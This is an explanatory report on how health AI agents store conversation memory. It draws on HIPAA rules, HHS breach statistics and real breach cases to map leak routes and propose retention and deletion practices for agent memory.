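# Protecting the conversation memory of health agents: lessons from breach reports and access auditing in electronic health records

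## What health agents remember, and how hospitals audit access to records

A health agent is an AI system that talks about a person's health and can use tools, records or messages on someone's behalf. It might explain a blood test, or phone people with diabetes every few weeks and pass their answers to a nurse. Most health agents keep information from each conversation for use in the next. Conversation memory is everything an agent keeps this way: transcripts, summaries, extracted facts and the indexes that make them searchable.

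People tell health agents things they would otherwise tell only a doctor. Hospitals have kept such confidences in electronic records for about two decades. Patients may be surprised to learn that care staff can open almost any record, and that the system logs each opening for someone to check afterwards. How well this arrangement suits an agent depends first on what the agent stores, which is much more than the visible chat.

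### Consumer services and hospital agents

Health in ChatGPT is a consumer service from OpenAI. Users connect medical records from US hospital systems, or data from Apple Health, and ChatGPT can then draw on them in its answers. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the US launch in July. On November 19, the company extended the service to Android, desktop computers and its personal AI agents and added reminders about preventive care, according to Davis Austria's *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (2026). With these reminders, the service can raise a health matter without a new question from the user.

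The design of ChatGPT Health has changed quickly. In January OpenAI offered a separate health space to a small group of early users. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, it promised "purpose-built encryption and isolation" to keep health conversations apart from the rest. By July the company had found that people with access held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside that space, and it ended the separation. ChatGPT can now use connected health information in any conversation, including one about where to eat. By default it asks permission each time, but users can choose to always allow access.

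Hospitals and clinics run health agents too, usually through a supplier. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, by Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, describes one that phones people with diabetes, heart disease and other long-term conditions. The researchers analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72, between May 2024 and March 2025. Nearly all of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, so the paper is more reliable as a description of the memory than as an evaluation of it. OpenAI also sells to hospitals, and in September 2026 it announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT with authorised patient records (Broderick, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, 2026).

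### An invented case

The following case is invented. Joan has diabetes, and her hospital runs an agent that phones her every two weeks. On one call she tells it that she is drinking again and has stopped taking one of her medicines.

The hospital has given Joan's daughter proxy access, which is her own login to Joan's patient portal. Joan's employer wants a letter about her fitness for work. A clerk at the clinic is Joan's neighbour. Months later Joan arrives unconscious at an emergency department.

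The emergency doctors need both facts within minutes, and the clerk should see neither. The employer needs at most a line about what Joan can do at work. The daughter's case is harder because she helps with her mother's care and may have good reason to know, but Joan told the agent and did not tell her.

### Where one conversation persists

Joan's words first enter the working context, the text that the language model processes while it composes a reply. The context also holds the operator's instructions and whatever the software has loaded from earlier calls or the medical record. The context lasts about as long as the call. The model retains nothing afterwards, so anything that persists is there because other software saved it.

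Software usually saves the transcript first, which is the full text of the conversation. For phone calls, it may also save an audio recording. A model may then write a summary of the transcript, which is shorter and easier to load next time. The summary can change the meaning, for example by turning "I've been drinking again" into "alcohol misuse". It is also not a complete list of what the software remembers. OpenAI explains on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary it shows to users may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

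Extracted facts are smaller. Each is a memory item, a single stored fact, summary or passage that software can retrieve on its own. In the phone agent that Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe, one language model works through the transcript after every call under four different sets of instructions:

1. It rewrites existing memories that the call has changed, merging old and new information.
2. It flags memories that are out of date or that the patient has contradicted, and the system deletes them.
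3. It proposes new memories for anything the existing ones do not cover.
4. It checks each new or rewritten memory and discards those with controversial or privacy-sensitive content, such as political views, opinions about race or gender, social security numbers and passwords.

The system stores the remaining content in a database, links it to the patient's record and keeps versions of it. Joan's call would probably produce two items, one about alcohol and one about the medicine. Neither resembles anything on the list of discarded content, and the system is designed to remember medical history and patients' concerns.

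On each later call, the software loads all of a patient's memories into the working context, and the model selects which to mention. The item about alcohol is therefore present even on a call about a change of appointment. If the daughter picks up the phone, only the model's selection can keep the agent from mentioning it to her. The study counted a memory as used when the agent referred to it, which happened in 250 of the 4,415 calls. Patients averaged 1.05 calls each, so there was seldom much to recall. A privacy officer would also want to know how often the software loaded memories, which the count of 250 doesn't measure.

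Loading everything works for a few dozen items but not for years of transcripts, so operators with longer histories build a search index. Software cuts the text into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a query about alcohol can find Joan's remark even if the two share no words. The index often stores a copy of each passage, so a search can still return the remark if the operator deletes the transcript but forgets the index.

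When the agent searches the web, writes to the medical record or sends a message during a conversation, the software commonly records the request, and often the result, in a tool log. These requests can include remembered details. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use memory to word a web search, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Similarly, the agent could add the word "alcohol" to a search for "diabetes support group" on Joan's behalf, which would disclose it to the search provider as well as put it in the log.

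Backups are copies of whole databases kept in case of failure. Operators rarely edit a backup to remove a single sentence from a patient, and instead wait for the copy to expire.

All this makes deletion awkward. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact but leaves the source in place. After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user disconnects a hospital account, the synced data is removed within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already quoted from it stays until the user deletes that conversation.

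Connected records can also enter memory through conversations. OpenAI said in July that it creates memories only from conversations, not directly from records, but a conversation may quote a record. The November 19 version of OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* confirms that conversations drawing on connected accounts can create memories when the user has memory switched on.

The same notice changed the terms on training, the process by which a company adjusts a model using examples. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that use connected health data, whatever the user's settings. In the November notice, OpenAI still promises not to train them on the synced data itself, but it may use conversations that refer to the data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

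### How a hospital controls access to a record

Hospital staff each log in with a personal account, so the system can tie each action to a person. Each account has a role that determines which parts of a record the person can open. A billing clerk might see appointments and insurance details but no clinical notes, while a ward nurse sees the notes, medicines and test results.

Each role gives staff broad access to records. Most hospitals do not list in advance which nurse may open which patient's record, because the list would be out of date by the next shift. Patients move between wards, colleagues cover for one another, and specialists give advice on people they have never met. Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, cite a study of colorectal surgery in which each professional was connected to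 an average of six others through a single patient's record. Wrongly refusing one of those people access could delay treatment. Hospitals therefore tolerate some improper access to avoid locking out a doctor who needs the record.

Hospitals check access afterwards, using the access log (also called an audit log), which the record system writes automatically. Huilgol and colleagues describe each entry as linking a viewer, an action, a time and a patient's record. Federal rules require hospitals to keep such a log. It was originally meant for investigating security breaches, but researchers now also use it to study how clinicians spend their days.

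A privacy office reviews the access log when a patient complains, and many also run routine checks. If Joan's neighbour, a clerk at the clinic, opens Joan's record out of curiosity, the system may well let her in, because she has a valid login and clerks open patients' records all day. Opening a record with valid credentials but no work reason is called snooping. The log records her name, and hospitals rely on staff knowing this as much as they rely on reviewers. Breach reports give reason to doubt that this is enough.

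The log has limits even when the viewer is a person. It can show that the clerk opened the record at 4:10 on a Tuesday, but not why. Huilgol and colleagues point out that timings also mislead, because a doctor who walks away from an open screen appears to be reading, and one with several windows open may appear to do less than she does. An agent adds another problem when it opens records under its own login, because the log then lists the software as the viewer instead of the person talking to it.

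### Whom HIPAA binds

The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are healthcare providers, health plans and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. Business associates are firms that handle health information for covered entities under a contract called a business associate agreement. Identifiable health information held by either is called protected health information (PHI).

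Whether HIPAA applies to health information depends on which organisation holds it, regardless of how sensitive it is. Joan's hospital is a covered entity, and the firm that supplies its phone agent is a business associate, so her remark about drinking is PHI in the transcript, the index and the backups. Had she typed the same words into her own ChatGPT account, HIPAA would not have applied, because OpenAI would have been providing a service to her and not to the hospital. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* states this, and Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) makes the same point about consumer health apps in general. Even when the hospital sends Joan a copy of her record through an app she has chosen, HIPAA still covers the hospital's original but not the app's copy.

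Some laws still apply to consumer apps. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information people give its health service may fall under Washington state's My Health My Data Act and a similar law in Nevada. Beyond such laws, users depend largely on the company's own terms, which can change substantially, as the revised training terms show.

A business associate agreement may cover only some of a supplier's products, and only some features within a product. OpenAI sells a separate version called ChatGPT for Healthcare to covered entities and business associates, and signs these agreements for it. The agreements do not cover "Improved memory", a feature that continually updates a broad summary from past chats. The feature is off by default. A hospital's administrators can switch it on, but OpenAI warns that staff should not enter PHI while using it. A hospital that wants this product to remember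 patients across conversations would therefore need a memory system that its agreement covers.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules under HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule governs who may use and disclose PHI, and its Security Rule governs how organisations protect electronic PHI. HHS has just changed the Privacy Rule and postponed changes to the Security Rule.

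The Privacy Rule amendments took almost six years to go from proposal to final text (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026). HHS published them on November 19, 2026, and they take effect on January 19, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities then have 180 days to comply, which puts the deadline in mid-July. From that point, they must meet a patient's request for records within 15 calendar days, half the old limit, with one possible extension of 30 days (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). Transfers of electronic records to a "personal health application" must be free.

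The rule defines such an application as one that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. It therefore speeds the transfer of records to services that HIPAA does not bind. Hughes reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026) that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS Office for Civil Rights, is "convinced" the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination. She may well be right, and people like Joan have a strong claim to their own records. But the rule also defines an electronic health record broadly, to include what clinicians and their staff create, gather, manage and consult. If Joan's nurse consults the agent's notes, those notes are plausibly part of the record and would be transferred with it.

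HHS proposed a stronger Security Rule in January 2025, citing a sharp rise in cyberattacks, the modernisation of health IT and the need for clearer requirements. The existing rule dates from 2003 and has changed little apart from amendments in 2013. Among other things, the proposal would require encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). HHS had aimed to finish the rule in May 2026, but *The Security Snooze Button* (EHR Association, 2026) reports that HHS moved it to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027.

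The association represents companies that build record systems and would bear part of the cost, but its objections are specific. HHS allowed two hours for an annual compliance audit, while the association put the total compliance work for a single developer at more than 12,700 hours. Most of the new requirements would have applied 180 days after the rule took effect, but the association wants at least 18 months for the largest ones. In a later post, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association added that the proposal calls for encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. It does not dispute the need for an update and concedes that the attacks have continued during the delay.

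HHS can move its July 2027 target again. In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that the department will finalise only the less controversial proposals. The firm may be right, but in the same July note it also suggested that HHS would leave the shorter deadline for records requests out of the Privacy Rule, and HHS included it in November.

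## What breach reports show about how health records leak

When a hospital or insurer finds that someone has seen, taken or sent PHI in a way HIPAA does not allow, it usually has to report the breach to HHS. The department's Office for Civil Rights collects these reports and summarises them for Congress each year. The breaches range from a single misaddressed letter to the theft of data on more than half the US population. The latest full figures are for 2024.

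### The 2024 figures

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 separates breaches that affected 500 or more people from smaller ones. It lists 663 large breaches, which affected about 242.9 million people, and 74,299 small ones, which affected 340,618. Hacking accounted for 81% of the large breaches, while 94% of the small ones were unauthorised access or disclosure, which includes employees reading a relative's notes and clerks faxing results to the wrong patient.

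Adding the two groups together gives this picture:

| Cause | Large breaches | Small breaches | Share of all reports | Share of all people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 108 | 69,773 | 93.2% | 0.6% |
| Hacking or IT incident | 534 | 885 | 1.9% | 99.3% |
| Loss | 2 | 2,593 | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
| Theft | 16 | 822 | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Improper disposal | 3 | 226 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

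A privacy officer who ranked risks by number of incidents would spend the budget on staff access and outgoing post, but ranking them by number of people affected would favour spending on servers. The average small case of unauthorised access or disclosure involved fewer than three people, while the average large hack involved about 452,000. Excluding a single attack on 192 million people lowers the hacking average to 93,000, but hacking still accounts for 97% of everyone affected. The HHS Office for Civil Rights found a similar pattern in 2023, with 732 large breaches, 81% of them hacking, and 68,315 small ones.

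Neither count measures harm. If Joan's neighbour, the clerk, reads that she is drinking again, the breach counts as one person in one of about 190 small reports a day. A criminal gang that copies the same sentence along with 93,000 other people's records may never read it. The gang could still do Joan serious damage, for instance by selling her identity, but the clerk knows who she is and whom to tell. The 0.6% is therefore a poor guide to how much unauthorised access matters to patients.

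### Where the information was

Each report also names the main place where the information was held. The four most important places were these:

| Location | Large breaches | People in large breaches | Small breaches | People in small breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network server | 418 (63%) | 238.5 million | 612 (1%) | 65,517 |
| Email | 164 (25%) | 4.0 million | 4,373 (6%) | 86,314 |
| Paper | 34 (5%) | 117,047 | 44,304 (60%) | 94,760 |
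| Medical record system | 20 (3%) | 184,532 | 15,209 (20%) | 44,084 |

Hospitals apply roles and access logs most carefully to the medical record system. That system was the main location of the breached data in a fifth of all reports, but those reports covered fewer than one in a thousand of the people affected. Most of the other people affected had their data on a server outside that system. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*, hackers took data on 5.6 million people from Yale New Haven Health in March 2025 without getting into its medical record system. At DaVita, which runs dialysis clinics, a ransomware group reached a laboratory database with data on 2.7 million people.

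This pattern should be read with some caution, because a record system itself runs on servers and two hospitals might describe the same break-in differently. Still, it should worry anyone who runs a health agent, because the agent's memory is stored on servers in several copies. A hospital could protect the screen where nurses read Joan's transcript but leave the index behind it in ordinary storage.

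Suppliers, which HHS calls business associates, hold many of these copies. They filed only 16% of the large breach reports for 2024, but those reports covered 85% of the people affected. Most of those people were affected by a single attack, the one that reached 192 million people. HHS describes the company attacked as a clearinghouse, but it must have counted the attack under business associates, because its total for clearinghouses is only 226,822 people. Without that attack, business associates account for 29% of the people affected and healthcare providers for 68%. The suppliers' share may be larger than these figures suggest, because a provider sometimes files the report for a breach at its supplier. Rosanes (2026), in *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*, reported from HHS data that business associates had a part in 43% of healthcare breaches in the first half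 of 2026.

### Break-ins

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. Attackers often copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so a ransomware attack commonly leaks data as well as blocking access to it.

The 192-million-person breach was a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which passes claims between providers and insurers. Many of the people affected had probably never heard of the company. The attack happened in February 2024, and Change gave a count of 192.7 million in its final notification 20 months later, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

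Investigators from the HHS Office for Civil Rights found that stolen passwords remained one of the main ways attackers got in, and that many organisations added a second proof of identity only after a breach. Once inside a network, attackers could often move between systems with few barriers. Some organisations had given administrator rights to shared accounts, so one stolen password could give an attacker access to a great deal. Attackers encrypted the servers of Providence Medical Institute, a group of medical offices in California, three times between February and March 2018, affecting 85,000 people.

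The HIPAA Journal reports that an intruder who spent about 30 minutes inside the network of Blue & Co., an accounting firm, may have copied data on 591,713 people. At Community Health Center in Connecticut, a hacker had access for eleven weeks before anyone noticed. Anne Arundel Dermatology could not determine which records intruders had viewed or copied, so it wrote to everyone who might be affected, up to 1.9 million people.

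Email was the main location in a quarter of the large breaches. Mailboxes accumulate test results, referrals and spreadsheets, though people don't usually think of them as databases. Solara Medical Supplies, which serves people with diabetes, had eight employees' accounts compromised by phishing (messages that trick people into giving up a password), which exposed data on 114,007 people. Children's Hospital Colorado had two email breaches. The first happened because multi-factor authentication was switched off on an account. In the second, staff gave unknown outsiders permission to access their email.

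That second breach is the closer parallel to a health agent, which works by holding permissions to read mail, calendars and records. A patient or nurse grants these permissions by pressing a button, and granting them to the wrong app gives an outsider access without a stolen password.

### Information left open, and trackers

Many leaks involve no attacker. In the largest case of unauthorised access or disclosure in 2024, a business associate mistakenly posted the information of 483,126 people on its own website. Those people made up 38% of everyone affected by large breaches in that category.

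Website tracking code can also leak health information, though less conspicuously. Blue Shield of California used Google Analytics to see how members used some of its websites, and the settings let member data reach Google Ads for almost three years. According to the HIPAA Journal, this may have included search terms and results from the "Find a Doctor" page. A search for an addiction specialist, if shared, would have revealed sensitive information about the member. Blue Shield notified up to 4.7 million people because it could not tell whose information had been shared. The likely harm was small, and there was no sign that criminals saw any of the data.

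The insurer unintentionally disclosed its members' searches to an advertising company by installing a useful tool without tracking where it sent data. An agent that adds "alcohol" to Joan's search for a support group makes a similar disclosure, and its operator could take just as long to notice.

### Valid logins in the wrong hands

Warby Parker sells glasses online and holds customers' prescriptions. In autumn 2018, attackers took usernames and passwords that had leaked from unrelated websites and tried them on Warby Parker's site. This gave them access to the accounts of customers who had used the same password on both sites, and the breach affected 197,986 people. The company noticed unusual login attempts in November, about two months after the attacks began. It reported similar attacks in 2020 and 2022, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights fined it $1.5 million.

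An attacker in one of those accounts could see an address, a prescription and perhaps some card details. With the password to a health agent, the same attacker could ask it to list every health problem the owner has ever mentioned, without having to search through past conversations.

A former contractor for Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants, a practice with 126 employees, got into the practice's medical record system three times and accessed data on about 34,310 people, including Social Security numbers. The practice had no procedure for ending people's access when they left. It paid a penalty of $1.19 million.

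Snooping by current staff is the hardest of these to see. The HIPAA Journal's *Recent Employee Snooping Incidents Highlight Need for Access Controls and Alerts*, an older round-up of cases, shows how long it can last:

| Hospital or clinic | Patients whose records one employee opened | How long it went on | Patients per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chadron Community Hospital | 700 | 5 years | 12 |
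| Trios Health | 570 | 41 months | 14 |
| Beacon Health | 1,200 | 3 years | 33 |
| Covenant HealthCare | 6,197 | 9 months | 689 |
| Berkeley Medical Center | 7,400 | 10 months | 740 |

The last column is a simple division, and five cases cannot prove much. But the two employees who opened hundreds of records a month continued for less than a year, while the three who opened fewer continued for at least three years. This would fit with hospitals mostly noticing volume. The round-up criticized hospitals for keeping the logs but not checking them regularly.

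All five cases were big enough for the large-breach list. Most cases are much smaller, and HHS says many of the small reports involve employees who looked up co-workers, relatives or friends. Joan's neighbour would need to open only one record one time, so a check for high volume would never find it.

### Messages to the wrong person

Misdirected messages are the most ordinary way for health information to leak. The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes patients who received someone else's records by post or fax, test results that went to the wrong patient, and membership cards put in the wrong envelopes. When Solara wrote to people about the phishing attack, it sent 1,531 of the letters to the wrong addresses and had to report that as another breach.

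Some of these errors came from software that had compiled lists of names and contact details incorrectly. Unlike a clerk's mistake with a single envelope, a fault in a mailing list can misdirect every letter in the batch. An agent that phones thousands of patients could likewise repeat a mistake across many calls.

HHS also mentions files that staff attached to the wrong patient's record. An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose Joan's daughter answers the phone and mentions her own migraines. If the software attributes everything said on the call to Joan, it saves the daughter's migraines in Joan's record without either woman knowing, and a nurse may act on them.

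### When the record is a conversation

The records stolen from Vastaamo, a company that ran psychotherapy clinics in Finland, held therapists' notes of what patients had told them, whereas most stolen health data consists of names, numbers and codes. An attacker copied the patient database and in autumn 2020 demanded 40 bitcoin from the company. When Vastaamo did not pay, the attacker began to publish patients' notes, and then wrote to patients asking each for about €200 to keep theirs private.

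The database held records on around 33,000 people, well below the average for a large US hack in 2024, even without Change Healthcare. Nothing in the HHS figures would mark such a case as unusual, but the contents of the records gave the attacker leverage over each patient individually. Patients cannot replace what they said in therapy the way they can replace a stolen bank card. An agent's transcript would be worse in one respect, because the software may save every word, while a therapist writes down only part of a session.

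Services that store AI conversations have begun to leak them. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a company that connects customers to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible storage bucket (an online folder that programs read and write). Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) lists among them more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, replies and timestamps. More than 26,000 compressed archives held conversation summaries and attached files. Some people had typed in their date of birth or home address.

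Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Its customers thought they were writing to the manufacturer, and probably few knew that 302.ai existed. Similarly, a patient who talks to a hospital's phone agent may not know that another company handles the conversation. Cybernews found no evidence that anyone malicious had taken the exposed files, and 302.ai took them offline after the researchers contacted it.

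A larger case became public in February 2026. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app with more than 50 million users, had misconfigured its database so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read it. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the independent researcher who found the flaw could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including complete chat histories, and analysed a sample of a million. Both totals are the researcher's own. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), the messages included requests for help with suicide.

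Neither company ran a health service, but people told both apps private things. WotNot, which sells chatbot-building software to businesses, including drug companies, exposed medical records, passports and CVs. SC Media reports that Cybernews found 346,381 files in an open storage bucket in late August 2024, and that the bucket stayed open until November.

In the summer of 2026, conversations with Anthropic's Claude turned up in Google searches, and strangers read about users' health. No one had broken in this time, and the software had worked as its designers intended. Users had made public links to their chats, many presumably meant for a friend or colleague, and search engines had indexed the pages. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counted at least 200 conversations, and International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search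 Results* (2026) reported that they included login keys for other software.

### What the figures miss

An organisation that reports a breach to HHS must choose one cause and one main location from a list, but breaches often have several. At Solara, a deceived employee, a stolen password and a full mailbox all contributed. The labels also overlap. HHS mentions posting PHI to public websites as one form of hacking incident, but it files the vendor's accidental posting of 483,126 people's data under unauthorised disclosure.

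HHS opened an investigation into every large breach of 2024 but into only two of the 74,299 small ones. Hardly anyone checks how small breaches are labelled, and the 94% figure rests almost entirely on the labels privacy offices gave to breaches at their own organisations.

A more serious gap is that organisations can report only the breaches they find. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment. The employee at Chadron Community Hospital snooped unnoticed for five years, and others are presumably still doing the same. So the reports probably understate snooping more than hacking, though nobody knows by how much. HHS also does not require notification when the information was properly encrypted, and its figures mostly omit leaks from consumer chat apps, which HIPAA does not cover.

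The totals for recent years are still changing. In February 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* put the number of people affected in 2025 at 61.6 million or more. By June, The HIPAA Journal reported 139.7 million, across a record 772 large breaches. Most of the increase came from Conduent, which does back-office work for insurers and government agencies. Conduent first reported 42,616 people affected and later raised that to 62.2 million.

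Organisations that do not yet know how many people a breach affected must give an estimate, and many enter 500 or 501. The HIPAA Journal found seven such entries for February 2026 and notes that organisations do not always correct them. The insurer Aflac entered 500 for a breach that turned out to affect at least 13.9 million people. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' public list includes a Texas provider's hacking report from August 11, 2026 that gives exactly 501 people, which looks like another placeholder estimate.

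Figures for 2026 deserve the same suspicion. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* counts 20.2 million people in healthcare breaches in the first half of the year. Across all industries, the group could not determine the cause of one in three breaches from public documents. In October, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a new total, far above earlier counts, for a single attack on a supplier of medical record systems. AI suppliers have also been breached. *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4 million people and that the stolen data included Social Security numbers and insurance details.

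I would still rely on the broad pattern, which held in both 2023 and 2024 and is too lopsided for mislabelling to explain.

### From record systems to agent memory

Server breaches, which expose the most people, threaten health agents in almost the same way as they threaten record systems. Hospitals already know a good deal about protecting servers, and that knowledge applies to servers that store an agent's transcripts. Snooping and misdirected messages are far more common, but they are a weaker guide to how agents leak information. In a record system, both begin when a person does something, such as opening a file or addressing an envelope. An agent can mention a patient's drinking to whoever answers the phone, even if nobody looked for that information or addressed a message.

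| Route | In health records | In an agent's memory | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a server | Change Healthcare, 192 million people | An attacker copies transcripts, the search index or backups | Well |
| Takeover of a mailbox | Solara; Children's Hospital Colorado | An outsider gets into an account or app that the agent uses | Fairly well, though the agent may also have copied the mail into memory |
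| Files left open online | A vendor's website, 483,126 people | Chat logs in an open storage bucket, as at 302.ai | Well |
| Tracking code | Blue Shield of California | Remembered details go out in web searches and other tool requests | Partly: a tracker sends the same fields each time, but an agent words each request afresh |
| Reused password | Warby Parker | An intruder logs in as the patient and questions the agent | Well, and the agent saves the intruder work |
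| Access that outlasts the job | Gulf Coast Pain Management | A former employee's login, or an old app's permission, still reaches the memory | Well |
| Snooping | Chadron Community Hospital, 5 years | An employee asks the agent about a neighbour | Weakly: the log may name only the software, and the agent can reveal a fact to someone who never asked |
| Misdirected message | Solara's 1,531 letters | The agent tells the wrong listener, or saves a fact under the wrong patient | Weakly: staff can check an address before posting a letter, but the agent picks its words during the call |
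| Loss or theft of paper and devices | A lost USB drive, 4,265 people | An unlocked phone with the chat open | Weakly: little of the memory is on paper or portable devices |
| Improper disposal | Paper records in ordinary bins | A deleted transcript survives in the index or a backup | Partly: the leftover copy stays in the operator's hands, but software can still retrieve it |

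## Deciding what the agent may keep

Deleting information early limits what a thief can copy from the server and what the agent can repeat. But Joan's agent phones every two weeks partly to check whether anything has changed, and it can't do that without a record of the last call. The operator has to decide item by item what to keep, then apply each decision to every copy.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, sorted 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that the field had concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or discarding it.

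### List the copies and give each a purpose

The operator first lists every place where a patient's words end up, including suppliers' systems, and records what each copy is for and when it expires. If nobody can name a purpose, the operator stops making that copy. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it. Encryption leaves the copy in place, so it suits copies that still have a purpose.

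For Joan's agent, the list might look like this. The retention periods are only starting points, and the hospital's lawyers would need to check them against state law and the hospital's contracts.

| Copy | Purpose | Expires | How deletion reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | Correcting the transcript | 7 days | Software deletes the file |
| Transcript | Checking the items that software drew from it | 30 days after that check | Software deletes the file and everything marked with its number |
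| Summary | Preparing the next call | At the next call | Software rewrites it from the items that remain |
| Memory items | Later calls | Set for each item | Software deletes the item and its old versions |
| Search index | Finding items | With its source | Software removes every passage marked with the source's number |
| Tool log | Tracing faults | 30 days | Software logs the type of request and leaves out the wording |
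| Supplier's debugging copies | Tracing faults | 30 days, by contract | The supplier confirms deletion in writing |
| Backups | Recovery after a failure | 35 days | Staff repeat past deletions after restoring a backup |
| Medical record | Care | By state law and hospital policy | The agent cannot delete from it |

Copies that people make belong on the list too. If the agent emails a summary to a nurse, the nurse's mailbox becomes another store, and Solara's breach showed how much information a mailbox can hold. The access log needs a separate, longer retention period, because a reviewer may need to know who opened a transcript after the transcript is deleted.

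### Keep, shorten, move or discard

Each item that software extracts from a call needs one of four outcomes. These questions settle most cases:

1. Would the agent or a clinician do anything differently because of this? If not, discard it.
2. Does a clinician need to know? If so, send it to one, who can check it and move it to the medical record.
3. Will the agent need it on a later call? If not, discard it once the clinician has dealt with it.
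4. Would a vaguer version do the same job? If so, shorten it and keep only the short version.

Suppose Joan mentions that her sister is getting divorced, and that mornings are best for calls because Joan works late at a bus depot. The agent only needs to keep "call before noon."

Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, built memory software that looks for 37 types of personal detail before saving anything and replaces each with a vaguer version. It may mask part of the detail, swap in an alias, turn a number into a range or have a model generalise the wording. The agent searches only the vaguer versions. The software keeps the exact values in a separate store and fetches one only when the task requires it and the user agrees.

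In tests with 100 invented users and 5,400 requests, Wang and colleagues found that this design improved personalisation while limiting needless exposure. It would work well for Joan's insurance number. It would help less with her drinking, because the sensitive part of that fact is also the useful part. She also can't agree to anything while unconscious, so that case needs emergency access.

Users may also be more comfortable hearing short versions. Sanz Ausin and colleagues cite a study in which users preferred an agent to paraphrase past conversations and had privacy concerns when it repeated their exact words.

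### An agent that edits its own memory

In the phone agent that Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe, a language model makes nearly all of these decisions. At each processing step after a call, the model receives general instructions, a few worked examples, the transcript and the existing list of memories. It deletes memories at its own discretion rather than on a set date.

Overwriting is the riskiest step. Suppose the memory records that Joan takes a medicine, and she now says she has stopped. The model may merge the two statements or delete the old one, and either way nobody has told a nurse. The system's old versions could help staff trace the change, but a deletion request has to cover those copies too.

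The study can't show whether this memory helps patients. Each additional memory the agent used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation, which the researchers take as a sign of engagement. But they acknowledge that longer calls also give the agent more chances to mention things. Among completed calls the difference was only 0.54 minutes, so much of the larger figure may reflect patients who hung up early. The researchers found no detectable link between memory use and satisfaction, but the agent had used memories in few of the rated calls.

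Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The data include at most 226 repeat calls, yet the agent used memories in 250 calls. The agent has no memories to use in a patient's first call, so either some patients must have spoken to it before the study period or a count is wrong. The researchers also argue that memories lengthen calls, citing an increase of 1.83 minutes per memory among calls that used any. Their confidence interval for that increase is 3.14 to 5.73, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

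More importantly for retention, the researchers could not assess whether the memories were accurate or clinically relevant. An operator that copied this design would need to check both.

### Keeping patients' statements apart from the record

Most memory software treats the user's latest statement as true. That is reasonable for a favourite restaurant but less so for a medicine, because patients misremember and medical records can also be out of date. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual-stream memory" design from the health company Verily that keeps patients' statements separate from their records.

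One stream holds what the patient has said. After each message, a model identifies what has changed and adds, updates or deletes items. The other stream is a summary of the medical record, with conditions, medicines, allergies and recent results. The agent can read this summary but not change it.

A second process, the reconciliation engine, compares each new or changed item with the record. It puts the item into one of four classes:

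- agreement, when the record matches;
- contradiction, when the record conflicts with it;
- gap, when the patient reports something clinically useful that the record lacks;
- no clinical relevance, as with a daily step goal.

For contradictions and gaps, the engine also rates severity, marks any immediate danger and cites the entries involved. Its instructions are to give a two-year-old medication list less weight than a recent one, but to keep treating an old allergy record as valid.

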